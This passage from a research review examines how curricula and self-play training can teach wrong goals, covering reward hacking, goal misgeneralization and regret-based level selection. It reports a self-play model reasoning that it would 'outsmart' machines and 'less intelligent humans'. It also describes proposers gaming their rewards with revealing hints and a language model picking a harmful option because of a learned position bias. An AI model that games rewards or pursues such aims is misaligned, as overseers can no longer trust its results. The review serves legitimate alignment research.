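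The proposer's reward now includes a reference and a penalty for copying, both picked by hand. Choosing these is much like designing a shaped reward, but a mistake has a more limited effect. If the checker is sound, a mistake changes which problems the solver practices on but not which answers count as correct.

### How much a trained proposer adds

Designers could avoid some of these problems by training only the solver. In Absolute Zero, this lowered the overall average from 46.8 to 45.4 percent. In the coding experiment in *CompassPlay*, coding accuracy was 55.0 percent with only the solver trained and 56.9 percent when the proposer was also trained on the difficulty reward. Math accuracy was about the same, at 48.0 and 47.7 percent. The solver-only figures come from a single run. The effect of training the proposer may be small because both roles share one model, so an untrained proposer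 still changes as the solver learns.

Training the proposer made a larger difference in Search Self-play. The full system averaged 49.5 percent on the seven benchmarks, while a solver trained with a fixed proposer averaged 44.2 and the untrained model 41.5. With the fixed proposer, the solver soon earned about 90 percent of the maximum reward, while its scores on two test sets rose and then fell. In the full system, the solver's reward dipped later in training as the questions got harder, but its test scores held up. Both solvers were rewarded by the same rule, but the one that earned more reward performed worse on the benchmarks.

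Chae and colleagues found that the proposer in Absolute Zero writes harder questions as training goes on. But when they changed its reward to favor questions that the solver gets right half the time, accuracy fell by 2 percent. They also gave the models many attempts at each test problem and found that the original model did at least as well as the trained one. This suggests that self-play mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues consider the proposer the critical component, but changing or freezing it had only small effects. This suggests that, at least for coding, a steady supply of valid problems matters more than the exact reward for writing them.

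### Where reliable checks exist

Defenders of these systems can reply that executable checks prevent the solver from being rewarded for wrong answers. Running the code in Python exposes a wrong output, and Lean rejects an invalid proof. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer such checks to a learned reward model, which a solver can learn to fool. This is a strong reply as far as the solver's answers are concerned, and the results with the filter on support it.

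But the check covers only the answer to the problem as written, so the contrived theorems and the renamed copies both passed. It also doesn't cover how the solver reached its answer. One model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and a reward for correct output does nothing to discourage this. Zhao and colleagues took the statement as a sign that such systems still need oversight.

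Reliable checks exist for formal proofs, exact calculations, games with fixed rules and programs that always give the same output for the same input. Tests can check other code, but only for the cases they include. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random outputs because their answers are hard to verify. Factual questions are harder to check reliably, because a stored answer may be only one of several correct ones. No program can decide whether an essay is persuasive or a piece of advice is wise, so a system for those tasks would have to rely on a judge model, human ratings or agreement among the solver's own answers.

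A proposer can also write the check. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it writes a complete environment as a program, including the reward function and the code that verifies success. The second premise then fails even for the solver, because the solver's reward no longer comes from the designer. SPADE checks that each program runs. For environments in which the solver uses simulated tools, it also tests the success criteria from several starting states and has a language model judge whether the tools can meet them. These tests can catch a reward that is impossible to earn, but not one that favors the wrong behavior.

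The proposer in this system also writes a hint for each environment. Part of its reward is the gap between the solver's average score with the hint and without it, an estimate of regret. The rest favors environments that the solver wins about half the time. If the proposer hides a prize behind one of two doors and the hint reveals which one, the solver wins half the time without the hint and every time with it. The proposer then earns a good reward for a game that teaches nothing. The instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one of their sample hints gives away the required steps "almost outright".

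Even so, the trained models improved. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on generated games averaged 58.3 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 percent for the best alternative with fixed environments. In a separate run on generated tool-use environments, the model gained more on benchmarks with tasks closer to its training environments, from 3.6 points on the least similar benchmark to 13.9 points on the most similar.

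## How a correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

A checker that never makes a mistake determines only which answers earn reward, and a model can reach those answers in more than one way. The model can therefore learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the parcel robot did when it followed yellow lamps instead of door numbers. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, can happen under any of the training methods described so far.

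*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. It defines the failure as earning little reward in a new environment because the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be able to do the intended task in the new environment, perhaps after a little extra training. In both definitions, the "goal" is whatever task best describes the agent's behavior, whether or not the agent has a goal stored inside it.

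Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence. When they instead swapped the partner for a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around every obstacle. It could observe its own rewards, but it kept collecting penalties and scored lower than if it had done nothing.

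Reward hacking is different again. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles was earning a lot of reward under a badly chosen rule.

| Failure | Skill in the new situation | Reward under the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Kept | High |
| Goal misgeneralization | Kept | Low |
| Incompetence | Lost | Low |

A designer who keeps measuring the reward after deployment can therefore notice goal misgeneralization, but may miss reward hacking.

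Langosco and colleagues also tested whether one can tell the two low-reward failures apart mathematically. They calculated the probability that a path through a small grid came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a mechanical rule with no goal. The probability was above 99.9 percent for a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 7 percent for one that had memorized a single route and got lost from a new starting point. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical for larger tasks.

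*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why a correct reward can't rule out learning the wrong goal. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both. If training may return any of those policies, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal outside that environment. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't predict how often training will go wrong. That depends on which of the tied policies the learning algorithm tends to find.

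### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Software generates new levels, so an agent cannot memorize a route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to move right, which on every training level earns the same reward as seeking the coin.

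The agents still picked up many coins. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin on 59 percent of the test levels. An agent that ignored the coin got it on 55.5 percent, because the coin was often on its path. A designer who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agent had learned to pursue the coin but often failed to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. An agent that always runs right would lose less than 1 percent of its average reward if it missed the coin on 45 percent of those levels, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents learned.

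Each agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the two parts learned different substitutes for the coin. In 950 images from the game, the reward estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it ran on through the wall in all 114 recorded cases, although its estimates peaked just before the wall.

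In CoinRun, the wrong policy earned as much reward as the right one. The same researchers also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, where they tried making the wrong policy earn less. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere within a region around the corner, going straight to the corner no longer earned the full reward, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. As in the lamp example, training did not find the policy that earned the most reward.

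A third game, Keys and Chests, rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key and gathering all of them was a good plan. With six keys and three chests, half the keys are useless, but the agents usually collected every key before they opened the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may prefer a proxy goal if it is easier to detect than the real one or comes up more often. For example, picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest. This is a problem for the advice to keep a sparse reward, because a rarer reward leaves more proxies that come up more often than it does.

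### When the right answer was always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a similar trap for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions with one correct option and three wrong ones based on common mistakes. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct answer could be any of the four options. In the other, it was always option A. The rewards were correct in both versions.

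The researchers used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Over three training stages, each model first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by its reasoning, and finally its reasoning followed by a letter. It earned one reward for choosing the correct option and another for using the right format. They then tested each model on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

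After training on shuffled answers, Llama 3.1 8B got 82 percent of these test questions right and chose A 26 percent of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got only 31 percent right and chose A 94 percent of the time. With the same change in training, Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from about 67 percent correct to 26 percent, which is close to guessing, and chose A 99 percent of the time.

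GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same problem, which helps explain how a correct reward teaches the model to choose A. When some attempts are right and others wrong, only the right ones chose A, so the update makes A more likely whether the model solved the problem or guessed. When every attempt is right, GRPO gets no signal from the problem. With eight attempts per problem, this happens 78 percent of the time for a model that is right on 97 percent of attempts, but only 4 percent of the time for one that is right on 67 percent. GRPO may therefore push stronger models less toward the shortcut.

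The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and rarely fell back on A. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed despite being larger than Qwen2.5 7B, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Mishra and colleagues conclude that designers have to measure susceptibility during training and can't infer it from the original model's accuracy.

Some models could still do the math but chose the wrong option. In one example, a model had to work out how much more one box of juice cost than another. It correctly calculated 11 − 9 = 2 (option D), then chose 3 (option A). Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was correct, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table gives the share of all test questions on which the reasoning was right and the choice was wrong.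 "Retrained" models were trained with the answer at A, then for 200 more steps on shuffled answers.

| Model | Shuffled (judge) | Always A (judge) | Always A (program) | Retrained (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% | 16% | 11% |

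The two measures give very different results for Qwen2.5 3B, so the size of the effect there is uncertain, but both show a large increase. In these cases the model could still do arithmetic and write a letter. The failure fits Shah and colleagues' definition well because the model's output shows the skill needed for the intended task.

The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 27 percent of the time after training with shuffled answer positions and 77 percent after training with the correct answer at A. The researchers also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. This model chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than violence. This test used a single prompt, and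 most of the larger models almost never gave the harmful answer.

Retraining on shuffled answers resembles a curriculum that ends on the deployment distribution. Some models went back to choosing among all four options, but others still chose A too often. On the general-knowledge questions, two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A about 84 percent of the time. On the question about killing, the retrained model still chose the harmful option A in 70 percent of samples. A designer who checked only whether math accuracy had recovered could easily miss the remaining bias toward A.

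### Goals that outlast their training stage

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more systematically what an agent keeps from an earlier training stage. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, for a total of 108 agents.

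Brown and Young tested what goals these agents had learned by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and included objects with colors and shapes that the agents had never trained on. The choices were surprisingly orderly. A single score per object, assigned separately for each agent, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

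Agents remained attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it and learned the new feature only weakly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross strongly favored red, but favored crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did.

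Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. It gives each color and shape a weight, and adds up the weights of an object's features to get its value $v$. An agent alone in a maze with that object goes to it with probability

$$\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}.$$

Training on an object raises the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed target. In the full model, some features can also be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the weight of another. In a simplified version without these effects, suppose that all weights start at 0 and the target is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it in the second stage adds only 0.5, split between red and cross.

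| Feature | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After both stages, a red cross is worth 1 and a red diamond is worth 1.25, so this simplified agent would still prefer the diamond, its first goal, to the cross it had just finished training on. If the stages came in the opposite order, it would prefer the cross. If the goals shared no features, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, both would end up worth 1 in either order. This agrees with the experiments, in which order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

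The full model, fitted to 298 agents (some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze), correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 percent of clear cases. Accuracy was 77 percent for a version that used only the last training stage, and 87 percent for a version that used both stages but not their order. An agent's preference therefore depended a good deal on what it had trained on, and much less, on average, on the order.

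In the 108 pipelines that Brown and Young used to study persistence, each training maze contained only one object, so an agent that still preferred blue never lost reward for it. The experiment shows that an old goal can survive a later training stage that doesn't test for it, but not that it would survive many mazes in which pursuing it loses reward.

### Easy stages and shortcuts

A curriculum makes tasks easier partly by removing things that can go wrong, often including the cases where a shortcut fails. Suppose the parcel robot's first trips are on streets with only one door. "Go to the customer's door" and "go to the nearest door" then earn the same reward, and the second rule is simpler because the robot doesn't need to read the door number. By the time it reaches a street with twenty doors, it may have learned to go to the nearest one instead of the customer's.

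Shorter practice episodes can have the same effect. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Monsters were almost always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to gather shields. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept gathering shields it no longer needed along with apples, so it collected fewer apples than it could have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200, because their training included time without monsters.

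An agent's own lack of skill can act as an easy stage in a curriculum. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a world where trees grow back slowly if few are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting faster always brought more reward, and it couldn't do much damage. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where trees could die out, it drove them to extinction and could never recover.

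Helpers pose a similar risk. The partner bot in the sphere experiment was meant to help the agent learn the order without a long search, much as workers brought materials to the agent in Co-Reyes and colleagues' factory world. But the agent in the sphere experiment learned to depend on the bot being right.

Friedl and colleagues give an example in which an engineer labels code as correct or faulty to train a language model. If the training set contains only code that the engineer can judge reliably, every label is true. But the model then earns the same reward whether it learns to say if the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say. These two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

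There is also good evidence that easy stages can help a learner get past a shortcut. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight pictures of insects into good and bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six pictures and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. One group saw the exceptions mixed in evenly. For a second group, exceptions rose from none of the trials at the start to half by the end. A third group had the reverse order. Everyone saw each picture equally often.

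The easy start strengthened the shortcut at first. In the second of five blocks, 88 percent of the easy-first group followed the simple rule alone. But in the final test, 65 percent of this group had learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44 percent of the mixed group and 19 percent of the group that finished on easy cases. Small neural networks trained on the same sequences showed the same pattern. The order of practice did not explain all of the difference, since the groups had also seen very different numbers of exceptions just before the test. When the researchers gave the networks another 48 evenly mixed trials, the harm from finishing on easy cases disappeared, while the benefit of starting with them shrank but remained.

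In a second experiment with 1,027 people, the easy-first order helped most with the exceptions among participants who had previously practiced a task with a one-feature rule. One would expect these participants to rely most on a shortcut.

In the mathematical model by Vastola and colleagues, a curriculum that began with wide exploration and then narrowed it could also keep the agent from learning to quit. If the exploration narrowed too soon, the agent still got stuck doing nothing.

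These results can be reconciled with the others. The people in the easy-first group eventually met an exception on every other trial, and found out each time whether they were right. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who was wrong could work out the right one. The parcel robot learns much less from going to the wrong one of twenty doors, because a reward of 0 doesn't show which door was right.

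A shortcut that works well can also slow later learning. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that an easy cue can speed up learning while suppressing the updates that would teach more informative features. It also cites earlier work in which misleading correlations passed from one task to the next and often grew stronger. So a curriculum is safest if its later stages include plenty of cases where the shortcut fails, and if the agent still explores enough to find what works instead.

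### Built-in traps, small agents and shaped rewards

One objection is that the researchers set up these failures on purpose. Someone who wanted a model to learn math would not make A the correct answer to every question. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. Brown and Young chose their objects and stages for a similar reason.

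CoinRun is a partial exception. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents cope with new levels, and put the coin at the far right of every level. The paper describes the levels' wide range of difficulty as something that "naturally forms a curriculum for the agent". Langosco and colleagues picked the game because it suited their purpose, but its training levels were already arranged this way, which was a reasonable design for a game. Shah and colleagues likewise found the agent that followed its partner in someone else's project. That case isn't entirely clear-cut either, because the agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner.

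Mistakes like these seem more likely in a curriculum than in a fixed set of realistic tasks, because someone deliberately simplifies the early stages. But no experiment cited here measures how often ordinary curricula produce a wrong goal that survives to the end of training.

The agents were also small. Brown and Young's agents had 4.8 million parameters, and each was trained only once, in one type of maze. The language models in the option-A experiment were far larger, though still small by current standards, and the biggest ones mostly avoided the shortcut. Larger models might do better because they can already solve the task as intended. But the shortcut in that experiment was very crude, and a model that ignores the position of an answer might still rely on a subtler cue, such as what an engineer is likely to believe.

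Defenders of curricula can also correctly reply that shaped rewards have the same weakness. Suppose CoinRun's designer had added a bonus for getting closer to the coin. On every training level, getting closer to the coin means getting closer to the right-hand end, so an agent that just runs right would collect the whole bonus. A potential-based bonus would add the same constant to the returns of the coin-seeking and run-right policies, leaving them tied. A bonus for moving right would be worse, since it would favor the run-right policy whenever the coin was not at the right-hand end.

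But shaping might sometimes help. If agents are drawn to proxies that come up more often than the real reward, a designer could add frequent rewards for progress toward the real goal. In Keys and Chests, the designer could give a potential-based bonus for approaching a chest while holding a key. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 argument by Singh and others that an agent with limited experience often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a well-chosen substitute. Neither Langosco's team nor the other researchers tested such a bonus, so it is unknown whether a shaped reward would teach the wrong goal more or less often than a sparse reward with a curriculum.

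## Curricula that search for situations where the wrong goal fails

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin on just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, their agents ran past it far less often. A curriculum could likewise add situations in which a wrong goal fails, without changing the reward, and so protect the designer's intent better than the original mix of situations would. Langosco and colleagues knew which wrong goal to look for, but designers usually don't. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied curricula that can find these situations even if nobody has identified the wrong goal.

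### Levels that distinguish two goals

In one simulation, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner on almost every training level, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner also leads to the cheese. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse could run to the corner and stay there, earning nothing on the intended goal. If walls cut off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns 0 on the intended goal.

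### Average return and worst-case regret

Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns range from 0 to 1, and $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_Q(\pi)$ are the average returns of policy $\pi$ on the intended goal in training and deployment. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at one within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

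Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training for the highest average return can stop at a policy that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

$$J_P(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_P(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad J_Q(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} J_Q(\pi') - \beta C.$$

This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

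If the yellow lamp hangs over the wrong door on 1 percent of training levels, a parcel robot that follows the lamp and ignores the true goal lowers its average reward by only 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward can therefore stop while the robot still follows lamps. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

The alternative is to make the largest regret on any level as small as possible, an objective called minimax regret. The lamp-following robot has a regret of 1 on every level with a misplaced lamp, however rare those levels are. Let $G(\pi,x)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $x$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if

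$$\max_x G(\pi,x) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_x G(\pi',x) + \varepsilon,$$

then $J_Q(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_Q(\pi') - \varepsilon$ for every deployment distribution $Q$ over the same set of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then be best on every level, so the minimum on the right is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels. They also proved the converse, that no other policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mix.

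The theorem's strong conclusion depends on coming within 0.01 of the best return on every level. This is much harder than coming within 0.01 on average, and the theorem doesn't show that any training method can do it. In practice, a curriculum that favors high-regret levels increases the return lost by pursuing the wrong goal. If it raises the share of misplaced lamps from 1 to 50 percent, following the lamp lowers the average return by 0.5 instead of 0.01. Heading for the right door is still the best policy on every level, so the objective remains faithful, and the larger difference in return pushes training more strongly toward that policy.

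Favoring levels with a low return would not work as well. A maze with walled-off cheese has the lowest return, but no policy can do better there, so its regret is 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected for low return in this maze environment, about 80 percent of the levels in the curriculum's store were unsolvable under most training mixes. The agents then performed badly even on ordinary levels.

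### How the search works

The curriculum keeps a store of 4,096 levels and updates it throughout training:

1. It draws new levels from the original training distribution, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates the agent's regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
3. In other rounds, it picks levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates. It favors levels with high regret and levels it has not used for a while.
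4. It makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new version if the estimated regret is high enough.

A replay method uses steps 1 to 3, and an editing method called ACCEL adds step 4. Editing can produce many similar levels from a single distinguishing one. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

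Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues either used the highest return an agent had achieved on the level or calculated the best return exactly. The exact calculation is possible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic environment.

### Three mazes

The experiments compared these curricula with domain randomization, which draws levels at random from the original distribution. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 percent of that distribution but nearly all of the test levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization began to teach the intended goal.

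| Maze | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the randomly trained agents kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. They still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

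In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method taught the right goal when 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The curricula generally raised the share of distinguishing levels well above the original, as the theory predicts.

Regret-based training took roughly twice as long because the agent also had to try levels without learning from them, but longer training did not explain the advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, random sampling did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

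The thresholds depend on how easy the proxy is to detect. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers included the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once, to encourage the wrong goal. When the input included each position once, even random sampling was fairly robust. So there is no general rule that 1 or 10 percent of levels is enough.

### When the estimate misses the wrong goal

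The search can fail when regret is estimated badly. In the Keys and Chests environment, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it estimated regret from the highest return achieved so far. Levels with only three chests seldom produced a high return by chance, so ACCEL underestimated the return possible on them, and therefore their regret, and the curriculum favored other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that editing levels made this worse by giving the curriculum more freedom to follow the bad estimates.

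*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider problem with the two usual estimates of regret. One averages how far the agent exceeded its own predictions, counting only the moments when it did. The other compares the highest return so far with the agent's predictions. In a simulated robot-navigation task, both tracked how often the agent succeeded, not how much it could improve, so agents spent much of their practice on levels they had already mastered. Choosing levels with high true regret worked well in settings where the researchers could calculate it.

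One proposed method selects levels by *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The method tests the agent on, for example, 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and mixes them with new random levels in training. Robustness was measured on the solvable levels where each agent performed worst. The method beat the regret-based methods it was compared with on four sets of tasks.

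Learnability is less suited to finding wrong goals. Suppose the lamp-following robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. The table compares its true regret, an estimate of that regret based on its best return so far, and learnability.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Best return minus average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp over the right door | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
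| Difficult street, half learned | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lamp over the wrong door, right door found by accident | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lamp over the wrong door, right door never found | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A street where the lamp nearly always misleads the robot gets the same learnability score as a street the robot has mastered. The estimate based on the best return identifies the misleading street after a single accidental success, but not before. The more consistently an agent pursues the wrong goal, the harder it is to detect the mistake with these scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for learning the wrong goal.

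### Newer ways to choose levels

Several later methods build on learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it from success or failure to any return by using the variance of the agent's returns. The paper also addresses a gap in the theory of minimax regret, whose usual guarantee applies only if the agent and the level-choosing program reach an equilibrium. Neural networks trained against each other may never reach one. The paper's method adjusts the probability of each level in a fixed set and gives the program a bonus for spreading its choices. Monette, Letcher and colleagues proved that this method converges under certain assumptions, but only to a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the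 best policy overall. In their experiments, they relaxed some of those assumptions to improve performance.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied a set of mazes, a small fraction of which require the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door. Selecting mazes by learnability worked poorly, and replay with either of the usual regret estimates worked extremely poorly. Their new score is high when an attempt falls far short of what the agent's own value estimates had suggested was possible. Replay with this score did best among the existing methods they compared. A program that used the score to build each maze as the agent explored it did better still, especially in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train.

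This score might also help find wrong goals. A lamp-following robot would predict a reward as it approached a misplaced lamp, and the score would rise when no reward came. But Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 on levels that the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible ones. Their method would therefore discard a street where the robot has never found the right door. They also tested whether agents could solve harder mazes, not which goal the agents had learned.

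A novelty score doesn't depend on past success. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method that combines regret with a measure of how unfamiliar a level's situations are to the agent, and they report that the two worked well together. A misplaced lamp might count as unfamiliar even if the robot had always followed lamps, but so might a new wall color that is irrelevant to the goal.

The newest comparison found no method that was best everywhere. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, running each combination five times. The table gives success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1, on easy random terrain and on structured terrain, such as stairs and slopes, that it had not seen in training.

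| Training | Easy random terrain | New structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels at full range | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Easy random levels | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Replay by estimated regret | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Difficulty rises as the robot succeeds | 62.3% | 45.8% |

Training on easy levels alone did better than regret-based replay on the random terrain, so some of the benefit that researchers attribute to the search may come from an easy start. On the new terrain, ACCEL did better than easy levels alone, but a simple difficulty ladder did as well as ACCEL. The robots had only one goal to learn, so the terrain comparison measures skill at walking. An easy start is unlikely to explain the maze results, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels for every method from the same distribution.

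### The worst case and the average

When the agent can't see everything relevant about a level, even the best policy may have regret that no training can remove, and guarding against the worst case can then conflict with doing well on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their theorem to this case, but the guarantee becomes weaker:

$$J_Q(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_Q(\pi') - \varepsilon - g.$$

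Here $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable average regret in deployment.

In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, where the agent can only guess which way to turn, the smallest worst-case regret is 1. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that a single policy can solve, the smallest average regret there is 0, so $g$ is 1. The best return on an ordinary maze is 0.9, so the guarantee allows an agent to pursue any goal in ordinary mazes, even if it never solves one.

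Beukman and colleagues propose minimizing regret in stages. Their method first finds a policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It then freezes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels that produced this regret, and repeats the process on the remaining levels. The agent keeps guessing in the T-mazes but also learns to solve ordinary mazes. In experiments with a lot of unavoidable regret, agents trained this way kept improving after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

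This remedy works when the agent can tell the two kinds of level apart, but it can't help the car when the ice is hidden. With ice on 5 percent of roads, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret earns about 6.07 on average, compared with 7.0 for always driving fast. If the designer knows how common ice is and wants the best average, minimizing worst-case regret is unfaithful to that aim. If the designer doesn't know, or wants protection on every kind of road, the lower average may be acceptable.

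### Whether the levels exist and the reward is right

A search can find a distinguishing level only if the software can produce one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed all distinguishing levels from the original distribution, neither replay nor their standard edits could bring them back. When they allowed edits to move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal.

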